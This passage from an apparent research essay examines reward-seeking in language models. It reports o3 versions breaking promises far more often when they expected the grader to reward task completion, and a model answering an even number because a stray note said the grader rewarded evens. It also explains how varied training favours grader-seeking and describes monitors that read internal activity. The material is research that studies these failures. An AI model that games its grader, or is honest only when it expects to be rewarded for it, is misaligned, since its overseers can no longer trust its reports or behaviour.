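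An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke its promise 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. Both copies of the late version had also learned what OpenAI's leadership wanted, so a lack of that information doesn't explain the broken promises. The late version also seems to have understood honesty well enough to be honest when it expected a reward for it, since it broke its promise only 9% of the time in that case.

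*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes a late version of the model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

To check the method, the researchers trained models to favour a particular party, such as the user or the grader. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party. When they set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little over o3's training, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority. But the size of the trend varied from test to test, and safety training might have changed the results.

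Models may come to side with the grader partly because their training is varied. Suppose a model practises on 1,000 tasks. If they are all of one kind, a habit that suits only that kind gets as much practice as the general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If they are split evenly among 100 kinds, each specialised habit gets practice on only ten tasks, while the general one can help with all 1,000. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

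Learning human concepts more accurately doesn't remove this problem. A model that has learned what people mean by "honest" can follow an instruction to be honest, but it can also better predict which answers a grader will consider honest.

### Reading concepts inside a network

Looking inside a network might reveal a difference that doesn't show in its behaviour. Anthropic already does this for one relevant concept, that of a grader. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs, in about 5% of the reinforcement learning episodes sampled, that the model was thinking about its grader. This doesn't establish that the model was acting to satisfy the grader, because a model can consider what a grader rewards and then ignore it.

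The concepts researchers find in a network also depend on their tools. Greenspan and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder may find a single feature for "scientist", while a larger one applied to the same network finds separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. They want tools that people can understand and that match the level of detail at which the network works. A tool that meets only the first requirement might find human concepts because its designers chose a level of detail that suits people.

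Even so, researchers have identified some of the concepts that networks use. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite studies that found patterns of activity for particular people, emotions and programming concepts. A network may also have concepts that people lack, as AlphaZero does, and these are harder to recognise because they have no names.

Finding a network's concepts also explains only part of what it does. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect networks to combine many partial programs and rules of thumb, and note that the mathematical link between this internal structure and behaviour in new situations is still unclear. Researchers might find a clear concept of honesty in a network and still be unable to tell whether the network will be honest when its answers aren't being graded.
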